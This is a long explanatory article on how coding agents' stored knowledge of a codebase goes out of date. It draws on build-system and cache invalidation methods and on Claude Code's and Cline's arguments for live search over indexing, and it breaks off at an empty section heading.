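# Keeping AI coding agents' knowledge in step with a changing codebase

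## What a coding agent knows about a codebase and how it goes out of date

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor, is a language model that completes tasks by using tools in a loop to read, edit and run code. When asked to fix a bug in a program of several thousand files, it will usually open only a small share of them. It otherwise relies on information recorded earlier, such as a search index built the night before, instructions a colleague wrote in the spring, a note from an earlier session, or the text of a file it opened twenty minutes ago. This information can go out of date when the program changes. The agent may then call a function that no longer exists, or edit a file based on lines that somebody has since rewritten.

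### Repositories, commits and branches

Software teams keep their code in a repository, a directory of files together with its history. Most manage it with a system called Git. When a developer finishes a piece of work, they make a commit, and Git stores a snapshot of the whole project. Git labels each version of a file with a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents change. The files on disk, which people and agents open, form the working tree and can include edits that are not yet in any commit.

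A branch is a movable pointer to one commit. Teams use branches to work on several changes side by side and merge them later. Switching branches changes the files in the working directory, as Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* explains, so "the current code" can mean different things. The main branch, a colleague's branch and the uncommitted edits on one laptop can hold three versions of the same file at the same time, and a copy that matches one version will differ from the others.

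### The agent loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's agent follows. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer. This takes little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) describes Ark, a small agent Valente built for teaching and research, whose loop is 18 lines long.

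A tool observation is the result of a tool call. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend the relevant observations each time. A model's context window is the text available to the model when it produces its next output, and every model has a maximum window size. When a conversation nears that limit, Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a summary. Ark uses a cruder method, sending only the four most recent steps and a list of the files it has already read.

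A file therefore enters the window as text and stays as it was when the agent read it. Some design choices reinforce this. Codex begins each prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. When a setting changes partway through, Codex adds a message at the end where possible instead of changing the older one. Ark's standing instructions tell the model to rely on its earlier read of a file instead of reading it again. Both choices save money and work well as long as the file hasn't changed since it was read.

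### How code gets into the window

Retrieval means finding relevant code or documents and placing them in the context window. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found two broad approaches. Eight use live search, where the model runs search commands such as grep, which looks for exact text, and then opens the matching files. Most of the others build a structured view of the code. Aider, for instance, works out which files refer to which and ranks them by how central they are.

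An index is a structure that software builds from the code in advance so that later searches run quickly. Some indexes store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text so that a search can find pieces with similar meaning. In Cursor's example, asking where the program handles authentication can lead to the file `middleware/session.ts`, although the word "authentication" appears nowhere in it. To find that file with grep, the agent would need a closer guess at the name used in the code.

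Vendors disagree about how much semantic code search helps. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) announced search by meaning for its agent in March and reported that tasks took 2% less time at the same quality. In the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, people writing for Cursor said that models had become good enough at text search that the embedding index no longer helped much. Cursor was winding it down in favour of a text index on the user's own machine.

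### Five places where the knowledge sits

A coding agent's oldest knowledge is in the model's weights, the numbers its developer sets through training. They hold an imprecise record of popular libraries and public repositories as they stood when the training data was collected, and normally nothing of a company's private code. Commits don't change the weights, so only further training or a new model can update this knowledge.

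Software builds the index, and people rarely look inside it. GitHub builds one automatically when a user starts a chat about a repository. Tools differ in when and how they update their indexes. Cursor's older index updates roughly every five minutes, according to the company's *Codebase indexing*. GitLab updates its index after a merge into the default branch and processes only the changed files, according to its *Semantic Code Search*. Cursor's newer text index starts from a particular commit and adds the user's edits on top. An index of the default branch alone lacks a developer's local changes. Microsoft's *How Copilot understands your workspace* describes a separate upload of workspace files that helps to fill this gap.

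Written documents come from people, or from an agent whose draft people then edit. They include ordinary README files and design notes, which an agent may or may not open, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tell agents how to work in a repository and load every session. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, studied 2,303 instruction files and found that about three quarters covered testing, 71% gave implementation details and 68% described the architecture. These things change, but the files grew by frequent small additions and deletions were less common, so old lines survive next to new ones. Reloading the file each session does not bring it up to date, because the harness only loads what somebody last wrote. Normally a person has to notice that a document is out of date and edit it. That takes effort, and in Valente's project 48 of the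 150 commits went into documentation.

A memory is a fact about a repository that an agent saves in one session for use in later ones. In Claude Code the agent writes these notes as it works, and an index of them loads at the start of each conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent should save information such as the user's corrections and decisions that the code does not show, and skip anything it could work out from the codebase, such as file paths. Each note records when it was written and stays as it is until the user or the agent edits or deletes it. A system could also delete each note after a fixed period.

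Tool observations are the most recent copies. The agent creates one whenever it opens a file, searches or runs a command, and usually refreshes it by repeating the action. But these observations can be older than they look. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can resume a saved session with its old history in place, and after a branch switch the agent sees the new files while the conversation stays the same. Claude Code does add a note to the conversation when a file the agent read earlier changes on disk.

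### What "stale" means

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a formal definition for tool observations. Let $o_i$ be what the agent received when it read a resource $R$ at step $i$, let $C_j$ be the contents of the context window at a later step $j$, and let $\text{read}_j(R)$ be what a new read would return at that step. Then

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_j \;\text{ and }\; o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

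In their example, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which sets free shipping to start at an order total of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the order does not qualify for free shipping.

Any stored copy is stale if it was correct when made but no longer matches its source. An observation was correct when made because the agent read it directly from the source, but a sentence in an instruction file or a memory may have been wrong when it was written. Staleness also depends on which version counts as the source. An observation from one branch becomes stale when the user switches to a branch where the file differs, and becomes accurate again when the user switches back.

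A plausible function name that a model produces but no version of the code has contained is a hallucination, not outdated information, and updating would not have prevented it. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, separate the two by comparing two points in a repository's history. They count a name in an instruction file as stale if the code contained it when the file first appeared but no longer does, and they discard names that the code contained at neither point. They cite the dagu project, whose instruction file still names a function, `runDAGs`, that was apparently renamed during a rewrite.

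Information can also be missing because nobody wrote a convention down, a summary of a long conversation left it out, or a file was added after the index was built. An agent that finds nothing may at least search, but one that finds a stale copy has less reason to, because the copy looks like an answer.

"Stale" is a better term than "context rot" for agent knowledge that no longer matches the source code, because it refers only to that mismatch. Treude and Baltes use "context rot" in their title for instruction files that fall behind the code, but acknowledge that it mostly refers to the decline in a model's performance as its context window fills. Anthropic's *Best practices* treats that decline as the main constraint on using Claude Code. It can occur even when every line in the window is accurate, and a ten-line instruction file can be stale in a nearly empty window.

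### One changed function in five copies

Suppose a clinic's booking program has a helper function that turns text into a time. It has always assumed London. The clinic opens a branch in Madrid, and a developer makes one commit that adds a required argument:

```python
def parse_time(text):              # before
def parse_time(text, timezone):    # after
```

The commit also corrects every existing call, and all the tests pass, but nobody edits the instruction file. Someone then asks an agent to import bookings from a spreadsheet.

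| Place | What it still contains | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Calls with one argument, from the public version of the repository at training time | Writes `parse_time(row["start"])` without looking the function up |
| Index | The old text of `utils/dates.py` | Searches, gets the old definition and copies its form |
| Instruction file | "Read all times with `parse_time(text)`" | Writes the old call, in this session and in each later one until somebody edits the line |
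| Memory | "`parse_time` only works for London. For other cities, convert by hand" | Avoids the function and writes its own conversion for Madrid |
| Tool observation | `utils/dates.py` as the agent read it, minutes before the commit reached its working tree | Writes the old call, having read the right file in the same session |

Four of the five copies lead to the same faulty line, which Python rejects with a missing-argument error only when the line runs. If a test reaches the line, the agent sees the error, reopens the file and adds the time zone, which takes a few extra steps. Otherwise, the error first appears when someone imports a spreadsheet. The memory instead leads to the hand-written conversion, which runs without error but leaves the program with two ways of reading a time, only one of which the team knows to maintain.

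Whether a stale copy does harm depends on small details. If the index returns only a path and a line number, the agent has to open the file and will find the new definition there. A checker that searches the code for names in the instruction file would miss the outdated instruction, because `parse_time` still exists and only its arguments have changed. If the repository is private, the model's weights never held the old version. The model could still produce a call with one argument because helpers like this often take one, but that would be a wrong guess rather than a stale copy, even though the line of code would be identical. Only experiments can show how often agents act on the old version and how often they notice the conflict.

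### The competing views

Developers and researchers who work on this problem hold five main views about what to do:

- An agent should store nothing and find what it needs by live search in the current files.
- An agent should have an index, and software should update that index whenever the code changes.
- Teams should write down what agents need to know and maintain those instructions as they maintain code.
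- Agents should save memories across sessions and compare each one with its source before using it.
- The harness should keep track of what the agent has already read and update or flag it when the source changes.

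## How build systems and caches detect outdated copies

Four of these five views keep stored copies, so each of the four needs a way to tell when a copy is out of date. Programmers had this problem long before coding agents. A compiled program is a stored copy of its source code in another form. Caches have the same problem with web pages and shared files, because they keep copies so that a computer doesn't have to fetch or compute the same thing twice. Build systems and caches use several methods to deal with outdated copies, each with known overhead and ways of failing.

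### Make's timestamp rule

A build system runs the commands that turn source code into a finished program and skips those whose results are still up to date. One of the oldest is Make, from Bell Laboratories. In *Make*, Feldman explains that he wrote it because programmers easily lose track of which files they have to recompile after a change.

Suppose a clinic has a small program in C that books appointments and prints letters to patients. Its makefile, which tells Make what to do, contains three rules:

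```make
clinic: diary.o letters.o
	cc diary.o letters.o -o clinic
diary.o: diary.c slots.h
	cc -c diary.c
letters.o: letters.c slots.h
	cc -c letters.c
```

Each rule gives a target, the files it depends on and the command that produces it. The lower two rules compile source files into object files (`.o`), and the top rule joins those into the program. Both source files use `slots.h`, which sets the length of an appointment.

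The build tool Make rebuilds a target when it is missing or older than a file it depends on, working up from the source files. If `letters.c` changes, Make recompiles `letters.o` and relinks the program, but doesn't recompile `diary.o`. If `slots.h` changes, it recompiles both object files and relinks the program. Checking for outdated files takes little work because the file system already records when each file last changed, so Make doesn't have to keep its own records.

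But a modification time shows only when something last wrote to a file. The `touch` command updates the time without changing the contents, which makes Make rebuild unnecessarily. Missing a needed rebuild is worse. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) point out in *Build Systems à la Carte* that Make needs file times to move only forward, and that backup software can break this assumption. If somebody restores last month's `letters.c` with its original date, the file looks older than `letters.o`, so Make keeps an object file that was built from different text.

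Timestamps can also miss very fast changes. According to GNU's *Timestamp Resolution and Make*, some versions of Make ignore fractions of a second, so a file that changes just before compilation and again just after, all within one second, can pass as up to date. Git also does not control modification times when it writes files to disk. If a repository contains both source files and files generated from them, the order in which Git happens to write them can decide which look newer. Branchaud (2018), in the Git mailing-list thread *[RFC PATCH] checkout*, reported test builds that failed because of inconsistent file times. apenwarr (2018), in *mtime comparison considered harmful*, calls Make's rule "very error prone".

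### Content hashes, traces and early cutoff

Comparing contents avoids all of these errors. After compiling `letters.o`, a build system can record the content hashes of `letters.c`, `slots.h` and the result. Mokhov and colleagues call this record a verifying trace. At the next build, the system hashes the files again and skips the command if the hashes match the trace. The restored backup now causes a rebuild because its text differs, while running `touch` doesn't cause one because it leaves the text unchanged.

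Hashes also allow early cutoff, which means stopping when a recomputed result is the same as before. If a developer adds a comment to `letters.c`, the system has to recompile it, but the compiler ignores comments and produces an identical `letters.o`. The system therefore doesn't need to rebuild `clinic`, which depends on `letters.o`. Make can't do this because rewriting `letters.o` gives the file a new time, which makes `clinic` look out of date. If Make left the old file in place instead, `letters.o` would stay older than `letters.c`, and Make would recompile it at every build.

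The inputs of some build steps aren't known until the steps run. A packaging step might read a list of files and then pack every file on the list, so a change to the list changes what the step depends on. Shake, a build system that Mitchell designed, records each dependency while the step runs and uses that record in the next build.

A trace can also hold the result itself, which a team can then share. If a developer's files have the same hashes as a colleague's, the developer downloads the colleague's object file instead of compiling. The bank Standard Chartered reported that a full build with a well-filled shared cache took about 5 seconds, saving up to two hours. Results for the Haskell compiler GHC were more mixed. A build from scratch takes about an hour, or 3 minutes if a commit changed only tests. But GHC compiles itself in stages, and if a commit changes the first-stage compiler,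 the cache helps little with anything built after it.

Some systems save time by hashing only the original source files, not the intermediate files. This rules out early cutoff, and it works only if each step always gives the same result from the same inputs. Mokhov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time and gets slightly different measurements on every run. Suppose the shared cache deletes the measurements but keeps a report generated from them. The next build takes new measurements but downloads the old report because the program hasn't changed, so the report doesn't match the new measurements.

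In the largest projects, even looking up every file's modification time takes too long, so Google's Bazel and Facebook's Buck have the operating system notify them of changes. If a file then changes while a step that uses it is running, the build system has to cancel that step and start again.

### A build that succeeds and is wrong

All of this assumes that the build system knows what each result depends on. Suppose the last rule in the clinic's makefile had left out one file:

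```make
letters.o: letters.c
	cc -c letters.c
```

`letters.c` still uses `slots.h`, and the first build works. Then the clinic shortens its appointments, and a developer changes the length in `slots.h` from 30 minutes to 20. Make rebuilds `diary.o` but not `letters.o`, because `letters.o` is newer than `letters.c`. It then joins the two object files and reports success. The diary now books 20-minute appointments, while the letters tell patients to allow 30 minutes. Neither the compiler nor the step that joins the object files detects the mismatch.

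Mokhov and colleagues define a correct build in a way that catches this. The build must leave its inputs unchanged, and for every target $k$ it must satisfy

$$\text{stored}(k) = \text{recompute}(k),$$

where the right-hand side is the result of running the target's command on the files as they stand at the end of the build. Running the compiler on `letters.c` again would give a different `letters.o`, so the build is wrong. Liu, Fang and Qian's definition of a stale observation applies the same test, with reading a file in place of compiling it.

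Content hashes would not have helped, because the trace for `letters.o` would contain only the hash of `letters.c`, which still matches. Sharing object files makes the error worse, because one bad file can reach the whole team and nobody may ever recompile it.

Such mistakes are easy to make. *Detecting Build Dependency Errors in Incremental Builds* (2024) cites earlier work in which dependency errors made up 52.68% of build errors in C-based projects. Such a count may well miss builds like the clinic's, which report no error. The paper also describes hidden dependencies, such as a header file generated during the build, which a tool can't find by inspecting the project before the build.

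One remedy is to watch what each command does. A system called Fabricate uses the operating system to find out which files a command reads, so nobody has to declare them. Bazel can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to expose files not declared in the build rule. Neither method covers everything, since the result may also depend on the compiler version. Mokhov and colleagues doubt that any sandbox captures every dependency down to the processor model.

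Excel, which can also be treated as a build system, is more cautious. Some formulas determine which cell to read only when they run, so Excel recalculates them every time. Some of these recalculations are unnecessary, but missing a needed one would leave a wrong number on the sheet. Excel also recalculates a cell when its formula changes, while many build systems don't check for changes to their own rules. An index must similarly be rebuilt when the embedding model changes, because the old embeddings become unusable even if the code is the same.

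### What expiry guarantees

Caches often have much less information about their sources than build systems do. A browser, for example, can't see the files on a web server. The simplest policy is expiry, which gives each copy a fixed lifetime, after which the cache discards or replaces it. Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, attribute its popularity to how little coordination it needs, since the cache runs a timer and needs no notifications from the source.

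*HTTP Caching*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for web caches, defines a copy as "stale" once it has passed its lifetime, whether or not the page has changed. A copy can therefore still count as fresh a minute after the page changes. When a server gives no lifetime, the cache may estimate one, typically 10% of the time since the page last changed.

Expiry limits how old a copy can be, and the share that is wrong then depends on how often the source changes. Suppose a source changes at random, on average $r$ times a day, and a new copy replaces the old one every $T$ days. The chance that a copy is still correct $t$ days after it was made is $e^{-rt}$. Averaging over the copy's life gives

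$$\text{stale share} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}.$$

In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this result for Stanford's stored copies of web pages. The table applies it to one source that changes about every hundred days and another that changes about every ten. GitHub uses the longest lifetime, 28 days, for its agent's saved memories.

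| Lifetime | Average share stale, $r = 0.01$ | Average share stale, $r = 0.1$ | Still correct at expiry, $r = 0.01$ | Still correct at expiry, $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 5% | 99% | 90% |
| 7 days | 3% | 28% | 93% | 50% |
| 28 days | 13% | 66% | 76% | 6% |

No single cache lifetime suits both sources. With a 28-day lifetime, three quarters of the copies of the slow-changing source are still correct when the cache discards them, while copies of the fast-changing source have been outdated for most of the time they were cached. When $rT$ (the rate of change times the lifetime) is small, the stale share is roughly $rT/2$, so halving the lifetime roughly halves the stale share and doubles the number of refetches.

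Renewing copies at regular intervals also reduces staleness. If the cache renews copies at random moments that average 28 days apart, Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for that case gives 22% stale for the slow source, compared with 13% for regular renewal. They also found that renewing fast-changing items more often doesn't always help. An item that changes every few minutes is outdated again almost at once, and the effort may do more good on other items.

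The formula assumes that changes are independent and arrive at a steady average rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that this described web pages well on 270 sites over four months. It probably describes code less well, because a module may go untouched for a year and then change thirty times in a week. Such bursts lower the average share of stale copies but concentrate them in the code that people are working on, which is also where they are most likely to send an agent.

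The Domain Name System (DNS) relies on expiry and accepts some errors. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) describe its stored entries as hints, meaning that an entry may be out of date and whoever uses it has to discover and correct the error by other means. A coding agent can sometimes do this by running the tests.

### Validation, callbacks and leases

A cache can instead check with the source that its copy is still current, a process called validation. On the web, a server can label each version of a page with an entity tag, which works much like a content hash. The cache sends the tag back with its next request. If the page hasn't changed, the server returns "304 Not Modified" without the page. Otherwise, it sends the new version. The IETF's standard also allows validation by modification date but treats entity tags as clearly superior.

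If a cache validates a copy at every use, the copy matches its source at the moment of the check. Each check requires a message and a wait, even when nothing has changed. An early version of the Andrew file system, which served files to many workstations, checked every time a user opened a file, and the checks overloaded the server as the system grew.

A cache also needs a rule for when it can't reach the source. A disconnected web cache may normally serve an expired copy, but a server can forbid this with the `must-revalidate` instruction, so that the cache must return an error instead. Under the standard, servers should use the instruction only where an unchecked copy could cause incorrect operation, such as a payment that silently fails to go through.

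With callbacks, the server keeps a record of which caches hold a copy and sends them an invalidation message when the original changes, so a cache can use its copy without checking first. Andrew's designers switched to this method. If a message doesn't arrive, the server still allows the change, and the workstation keeps using the old file. Andrew limited the damage by having workstations check in with the server every ten minutes.

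An invalidation message can also miss copies that aren't on its route. A web cache that forwards a request to change a page must invalidate its own copy, but the request doesn't reach other caches. Similarly, an agent that refreshes its copy of a file only after its own edits misses a colleague's edits, which don't pass through it.

Callbacks, which invalidate a copy when its source changes, usually add less overhead than expiry when copies have to be very fresh. In Mao and colleagues' model, the overhead of expiry grows in inverse proportion to the lifetime of a copy, while invalidation adds overhead only when the source changes. In one of their examples, where nine requests in ten are reads, invalidation has about a tenth of the overhead of expiry if messages add nearly none, and about a fifth if a message adds as much as fetching the item. Expiry may have less overhead when a source changes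 constantly and is rarely read.

They also compare marking a copy as invalid with sending the new version straight away. If $p$ is the share of requests that are reads, and copies have to be almost perfectly fresh, sending the new version is cheaper when

$$c_\text{update} < p\,(c_\text{miss} + c_\text{invalidate}),$$

where $c_\text{miss}$ is the cost of fetching an item that the cache lacks. By the same reasoning, software that recomputes an index entry after every edit wastes effort if agents edit the file often and seldom search it.

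Unlike callbacks, leases prevent a cache from using an outdated copy even when the server can't reach it. The server gives the cache a copy and guarantees that, for perhaps ten seconds, nobody will change the original without the cache's approval. The cache can use the copy freely during that time. A change to the file has to wait until every cache with a lease approves it and discards its copy. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for its lease to expire before allowing the change. By then, the unreachable cache no longer treats its copy as current.

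The guarantee is strong. Lost messages and crashes can't leave a cache using an old file, although a server clock that runs too fast or a client clock that runs too slow can. Gray and Cheriton estimated the cost from file use on V, an experimental system at Stanford. When only one cache holds a file, leases of $t$ seconds cut the number of checks to about

$$\frac{1}{1 + Rt}$$

of what validation at every read would need, where $R$ is the number of reads per second. With their measured rate of 0.864 and a ten-second lease, this comes to about 10%. Total server traffic fell by 27%, to within 5% of what a lease of unlimited length would have achieved.

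A short lease works for a file server, where a write can wait a few seconds. An agent may depend on a file for an hour, and a lease of that length could prevent a colleague from committing until the agent finished or released it.

### Three conditions for exact invalidation

Invalidation is exact if it marks a copy as unusable whenever a change to the source has made it wrong, and at no other time. Build systems come close to this, and their methods rest on three conditions:

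- **Known inputs.** The system can list everything the copy came from. The clinic's letters went wrong because one input was missing from the list.
- **Repeatable derivation.** The same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise matching inputs don't guarantee a matching result, as with the profiler's report, and early cutoff stops working.
- **Cheap comparison.** Checking for a change costs much less than doing the work again.

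The copies that coding agents use meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Stored copy | Known inputs | Repeatable derivation | Cheap comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of one function | Yes: its text, the model and the rule for splitting files | Yes, apart from tiny numerical differences | Yes, by content hash |
| Call graph | Mostly: source files, settings and library versions | Yes | Yes, file by file |
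| Prose summary | No | No | For the wording, but not for the meaning |
| Memory | Only if it cites its source | No | For a cited line, but not for the claim |

Embeddings are the easiest case because each represents only its own function's text. If the hash of that text and the embedding model are unchanged, the embedding is still valid. When `parse_time` gains an argument, for example, the embeddings of unedited functions remain correct. Some indexes arrange these hashes in a Merkle tree, so one comparison can cover a whole directory.

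A call graph records which functions call which others. Software can regenerate it from the same files and get the same result. Early cutoff works well here, because the graph doesn't change when a developer rewrites the inside of a function but leaves its calls alone. The graph has to depend on the list of files as well as their contents, because adding a file can change where an existing call leads even if no existing file has changed. In Python, for example, a new file called `dates.py` can be imported in place of a library module with the same name. Mokhov and colleagues discuss a similar case, where a step depends on a file being absent and has to run again once somebody creates it.

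Prose fails the first condition because nobody knows everything that went into it. A developer who writes "read all times with `parse_time`" may have looked at one file, remembered a bug from last year and talked to a colleague. A sentence such as "no other module writes to the bookings table" depends on every file in the repository, including any added later. If an agent writes the summary, the harness can log which files it opened, much as Fabricate logs what a command reads. But the log will include files that contributed nothing and omit knowledge already in the model's weights.

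It fails the second because there are many accurate ways to describe the same code. A model that summarises a file twice will usually word the two summaries differently, so a difference between the old summary and a new one doesn't show that the old one is wrong. Build systems can cope with some variation of this kind. Mokhov and colleagues require only that the stored result of a step involving chance be one of the possible results. In their example, a formula adds either 1 or 2 to a number, so software has just two values to check. The possible results of summarising a file are all its accurate summaries, so someone has to read the code to judge whether an old summary is among them.

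A memory is prose too, but it is often short and about one thing, which makes it easier to tie to a source. If the agent saves the note that `parse_time` works only for London with the path `utils/dates.py` and the file's hash, the commit that adds the time zone changes the hash, and the system can flag the note. It would also flag the note if someone fixed a typo in a comment in that file. If the limit had come from a settings file that the note didn't cite, a change there would go unnoticed, just as the change to `slots.h` did. Some memories have no source in the repository. When a user tells an agent to keep its commits small and later changes their mind, no file changes, so the agent will find out only if the user says so.

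## The case for reading the live code and storing nothing

The surest way to avoid outdated copies is to make none. An agent that relies on live search opens the current files whenever it needs to know something, so what it sees matches the file at the moment of reading. Nobody has to decide how long a copy stays valid, record its inputs or compare its hash. Uncommitted edits and branch switches need no special handling either, because the next search runs on whatever files are then on disk.

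### Finding one bug by live search

Suppose the clinic's patients in Madrid complain that their reminders, due 24 hours before an appointment, arrive an hour late. A developer passes the complaint to a coding agent that has not yet seen any of the program's several hundred files. The agent might proceed like this:

1. It lists the files whose names contain "remind". The tool returns two paths, `jobs/reminders.py` and `tests/test_reminders.py`, without their contents.
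2. It reads `jobs/reminders.py`. One line works out when to send each message, using `parse_time` from `utils/dates.py` and a constant called `DEFAULT_ZONE`.
3. It follows the first of these references and reads `utils/dates.py`. The function interprets a time in whatever zone the caller passes, so it works correctly if it gets the right zone.
4. It searches all files for `DEFAULT_ZONE` and gets three lines:

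```
settings.py:14:       DEFAULT_ZONE = "Europe/London"
jobs/reminders.py:3:  from settings import DEFAULT_ZONE
jobs/reminders.py:22: send_at = parse_time(booking.start, DEFAULT_ZONE) - timedelta(hours=24)
```

5. This explains the hour. The program reads a 10:00 appointment in Madrid as 10:00 in London, which is 11:00 in Madrid. The agent now searches for `parse_time(` to see how other code chooses a zone, and finds that the booking form passes `clinic.timezone`.
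6. It reads `bookings/models.py` to confirm that each booking records its clinic, changes line 22 to use `booking.clinic.timezone`, adds a test for Madrid and runs the tests.

Each result determined the next query. *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase. Here's What It Does Instead* on Vadim's blog explains that listing and searching files before reading them also saves space in the context window, because listing returns only paths and a text search returns only matching lines, while reading a file adds all its contents. Claude Code can also hand a long investigation to a second, read-only agent with its own context window, so only the findings enter the main conversation.

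An index could have shortened the search here, but not much of the reading, because the agent had to open `jobs/reminders.py` before editing it. An index built before the time-zone commit would also have returned the old `parse_time`, which takes no time zone, and led the agent towards the wrong fix.

### Why Claude Code dropped its vector database

*Agentic search*, on Vadim's blog, quotes an X post by Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code. Early versions used a local vector database, which stores embeddings and finds the ones closest to a query, but the team found that "agentic search generally works better". Cherny added that it was simpler and avoided problems with security, privacy, staleness and reliability.

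Cherny gave a longer account on the Latent Space podcast in May 2025. According to the edited transcript in hoctroviet's *Claude Code*, the team began with off-the-shelf embeddings from the company Voyage, which worked fairly well, and then tried several kinds of search tool. To the team's surprise, ordinary searches of file names and text did much better than everything else. Cherny also objected to keeping an index because the code drifts out of step with it, which complicates the system, and because it has to be stored somewhere, which creates a security risk. In a later interview, summarised in The Pixel Pioneers' *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), Cherny said the team had also tried having a model index the code recursively, and again preferred plain search.

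These arguments are separate, because live search would be the right choice even over an always-current index if it finds better material, whereas a fast enough index would remove its advantage if it only avoids staleness. As Vadim's blog points out, Anthropic has not published the evaluations behind its claim that live search finds better material, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or on what kind of code. Anthropic has since kept its position. NeuronFeed's *Augment Code challenges lean AI coding harness approach with semantic retrieval* reports that Cat Wu, who leads the product, told Ars Technica that Anthropic's evaluations showed no measurable gain from semantic tools for navigating code.

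Anthropic puts more weight on staleness in *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026), arguing that the software that computes embeddings can fall hours, days or even weeks behind when thousands of engineers are committing code. A search then returns a function the team renamed two weeks ago, or refers to a module the team has deleted, and nothing in the result shows that it is out of date.

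A delay of weeks suggests a badly run index, since Cursor's older one updates about every five minutes. But an index that is out of date by any amount can return a deleted function without warning, whereas a search of the current files finds no definition.

The trade-off, according to Anthropic, is that live search works best when the agent starts with enough information to know where to look. Searching for a vague pattern across a billion lines would fill the context window before the work began. The company therefore advises teams to start the agent in the relevant subdirectory, exclude generated files from searches, and write layered CLAUDE.md files. Where the directory names explain little, it suggests adding a map with one line on each top-level folder.

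Much of this advice brings back stored copies. A map of the folders is wrong as soon as somebody moves one, and the CLAUDE.md files need upkeep like any other document. Anthropic also recommends language servers, which let a code editor jump to a function's definition or list its uses. A text search for a common name may return thousands of lines, while a language server returns only the references to one particular function. To do that, it normally keeps a table of names in memory and updates it as files change, which amounts to a small index. In a large codebase, then, Claude Code stores little and reads the actual code before acting on it, an approach that is easier to defend than storing nothing.

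### Cline's version of the argument

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent of the same name, takes a similar position in *Why Cline Doesn't Index Your Codebase*. It shares Anthropic's worries about staleness and security and adds an objection that would apply even to an up-to-date index. To compute embeddings, software cuts the code into chunks. A function call may land in one chunk and the function's definition in another, so a similarity search can return one without the other. An agent that follows imports from file to file sees how the pieces connect.

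The post illustrates this with a request to add error handling to a function that processes payments. A similarity search looks for code related to "payment" and "error", may miss the team's own error-handling framework, and leads to a generic solution. Cline's agent finds the payment function, follows its imports to the team's error-handling code, looks at similar functions and checks what the callers expect. The example is invented, and it assumes that an agent with an index would stop at the chunks it got back. An agent could also use an index to find the first file and then follow the imports from there.

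Nik Pash, Cline's head of AI, describes the recommended order of steps in jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents (And You Should Too)* (2025). (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, by which Pash means retrieval by embeddings.) The agent first looks at folder and file names, then reads whole files to understand what they import, and then searches for specific patterns. Pash compares this to a senior engineer meeting a new codebase, and expects elaborate retrieval systems to matter less as models improve. According to Pash, large companies told Cline that its basic tools worked well in their codebases. However, companies that had tried the tools and given up were less likely to get in touch.

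### What live search does not cure

Live search reads the files on one machine, which may be behind the team's main branch. Suppose a colleague fixed the Madrid reminders last week by moving them into a new module, but the developer's working tree is two weeks old. The agent reads the files on disk correctly, but it fixes the bug a second time, in a file that the main branch no longer contains. The agent could run `git fetch`, which downloads newer commits without changing the working tree, and then compare the two versions, but nothing in the old files would prompt it to.

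Current code can also contain a lot of outdated practice. If forty calls to `parse_time` had passed `DEFAULT_ZONE` and only three had passed `clinic.timezone`, because the team had just begun to switch, step 5 would have led the agent to copy the old practice. Cline's procedure has the same problem, since it has the agent look at similar functions to learn how the team does things. In the 2026 interview, Cherny said that half-finished migrations confuse both people and models, and advised teams to finish any migration they start. Finishing a migration removes the misleading examples, which no search method can do.

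Comments have a related problem. If the comment above `parse_time` still describes it as always returning London time, a search returns that comment along with the new code. The comment is in effect a stored copy in the same file as its source, and since Python ignores comments, no test will fail when one is out of date. According to *Insights on Claude Code (from Latent Space Podcast)*, a post on vladg's blog, Anthropic ran an automated job in one of its internal repositories in which Claude Code checked that comments matched the code and committed corrections.

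Some of what an agent needs isn't in the files. The clinic's database holds each branch's time zone, and if somebody entered London's time zone for the Madrid branch, the repaired line 22 would look right but reminders would still go out late. The service that delivers the messages may be in another repository that the agent can't open. Anthropic's solution is to connect the agent to such systems through MCP servers, programs that offer it extra tools under a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Querying a running database is still a live read, but somebody has to build the connection and decide what the agent may see.

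Fast search tools such as ripgrep can miss even files that are on the disk, because they normally skip anything on the repository's ignore list. As offnote's *The Surprising Return of Boring Tools* notes, this usually keeps irrelevant material out of the results. But if a function is defined only in a generated file on that list, the search won't find the definition.

A live read can also go out of date. The text of `jobs/reminders.py` that the agent read in step 2 stays in its context window, but somebody may change the file before step 6.

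### Repeated work and missed wording

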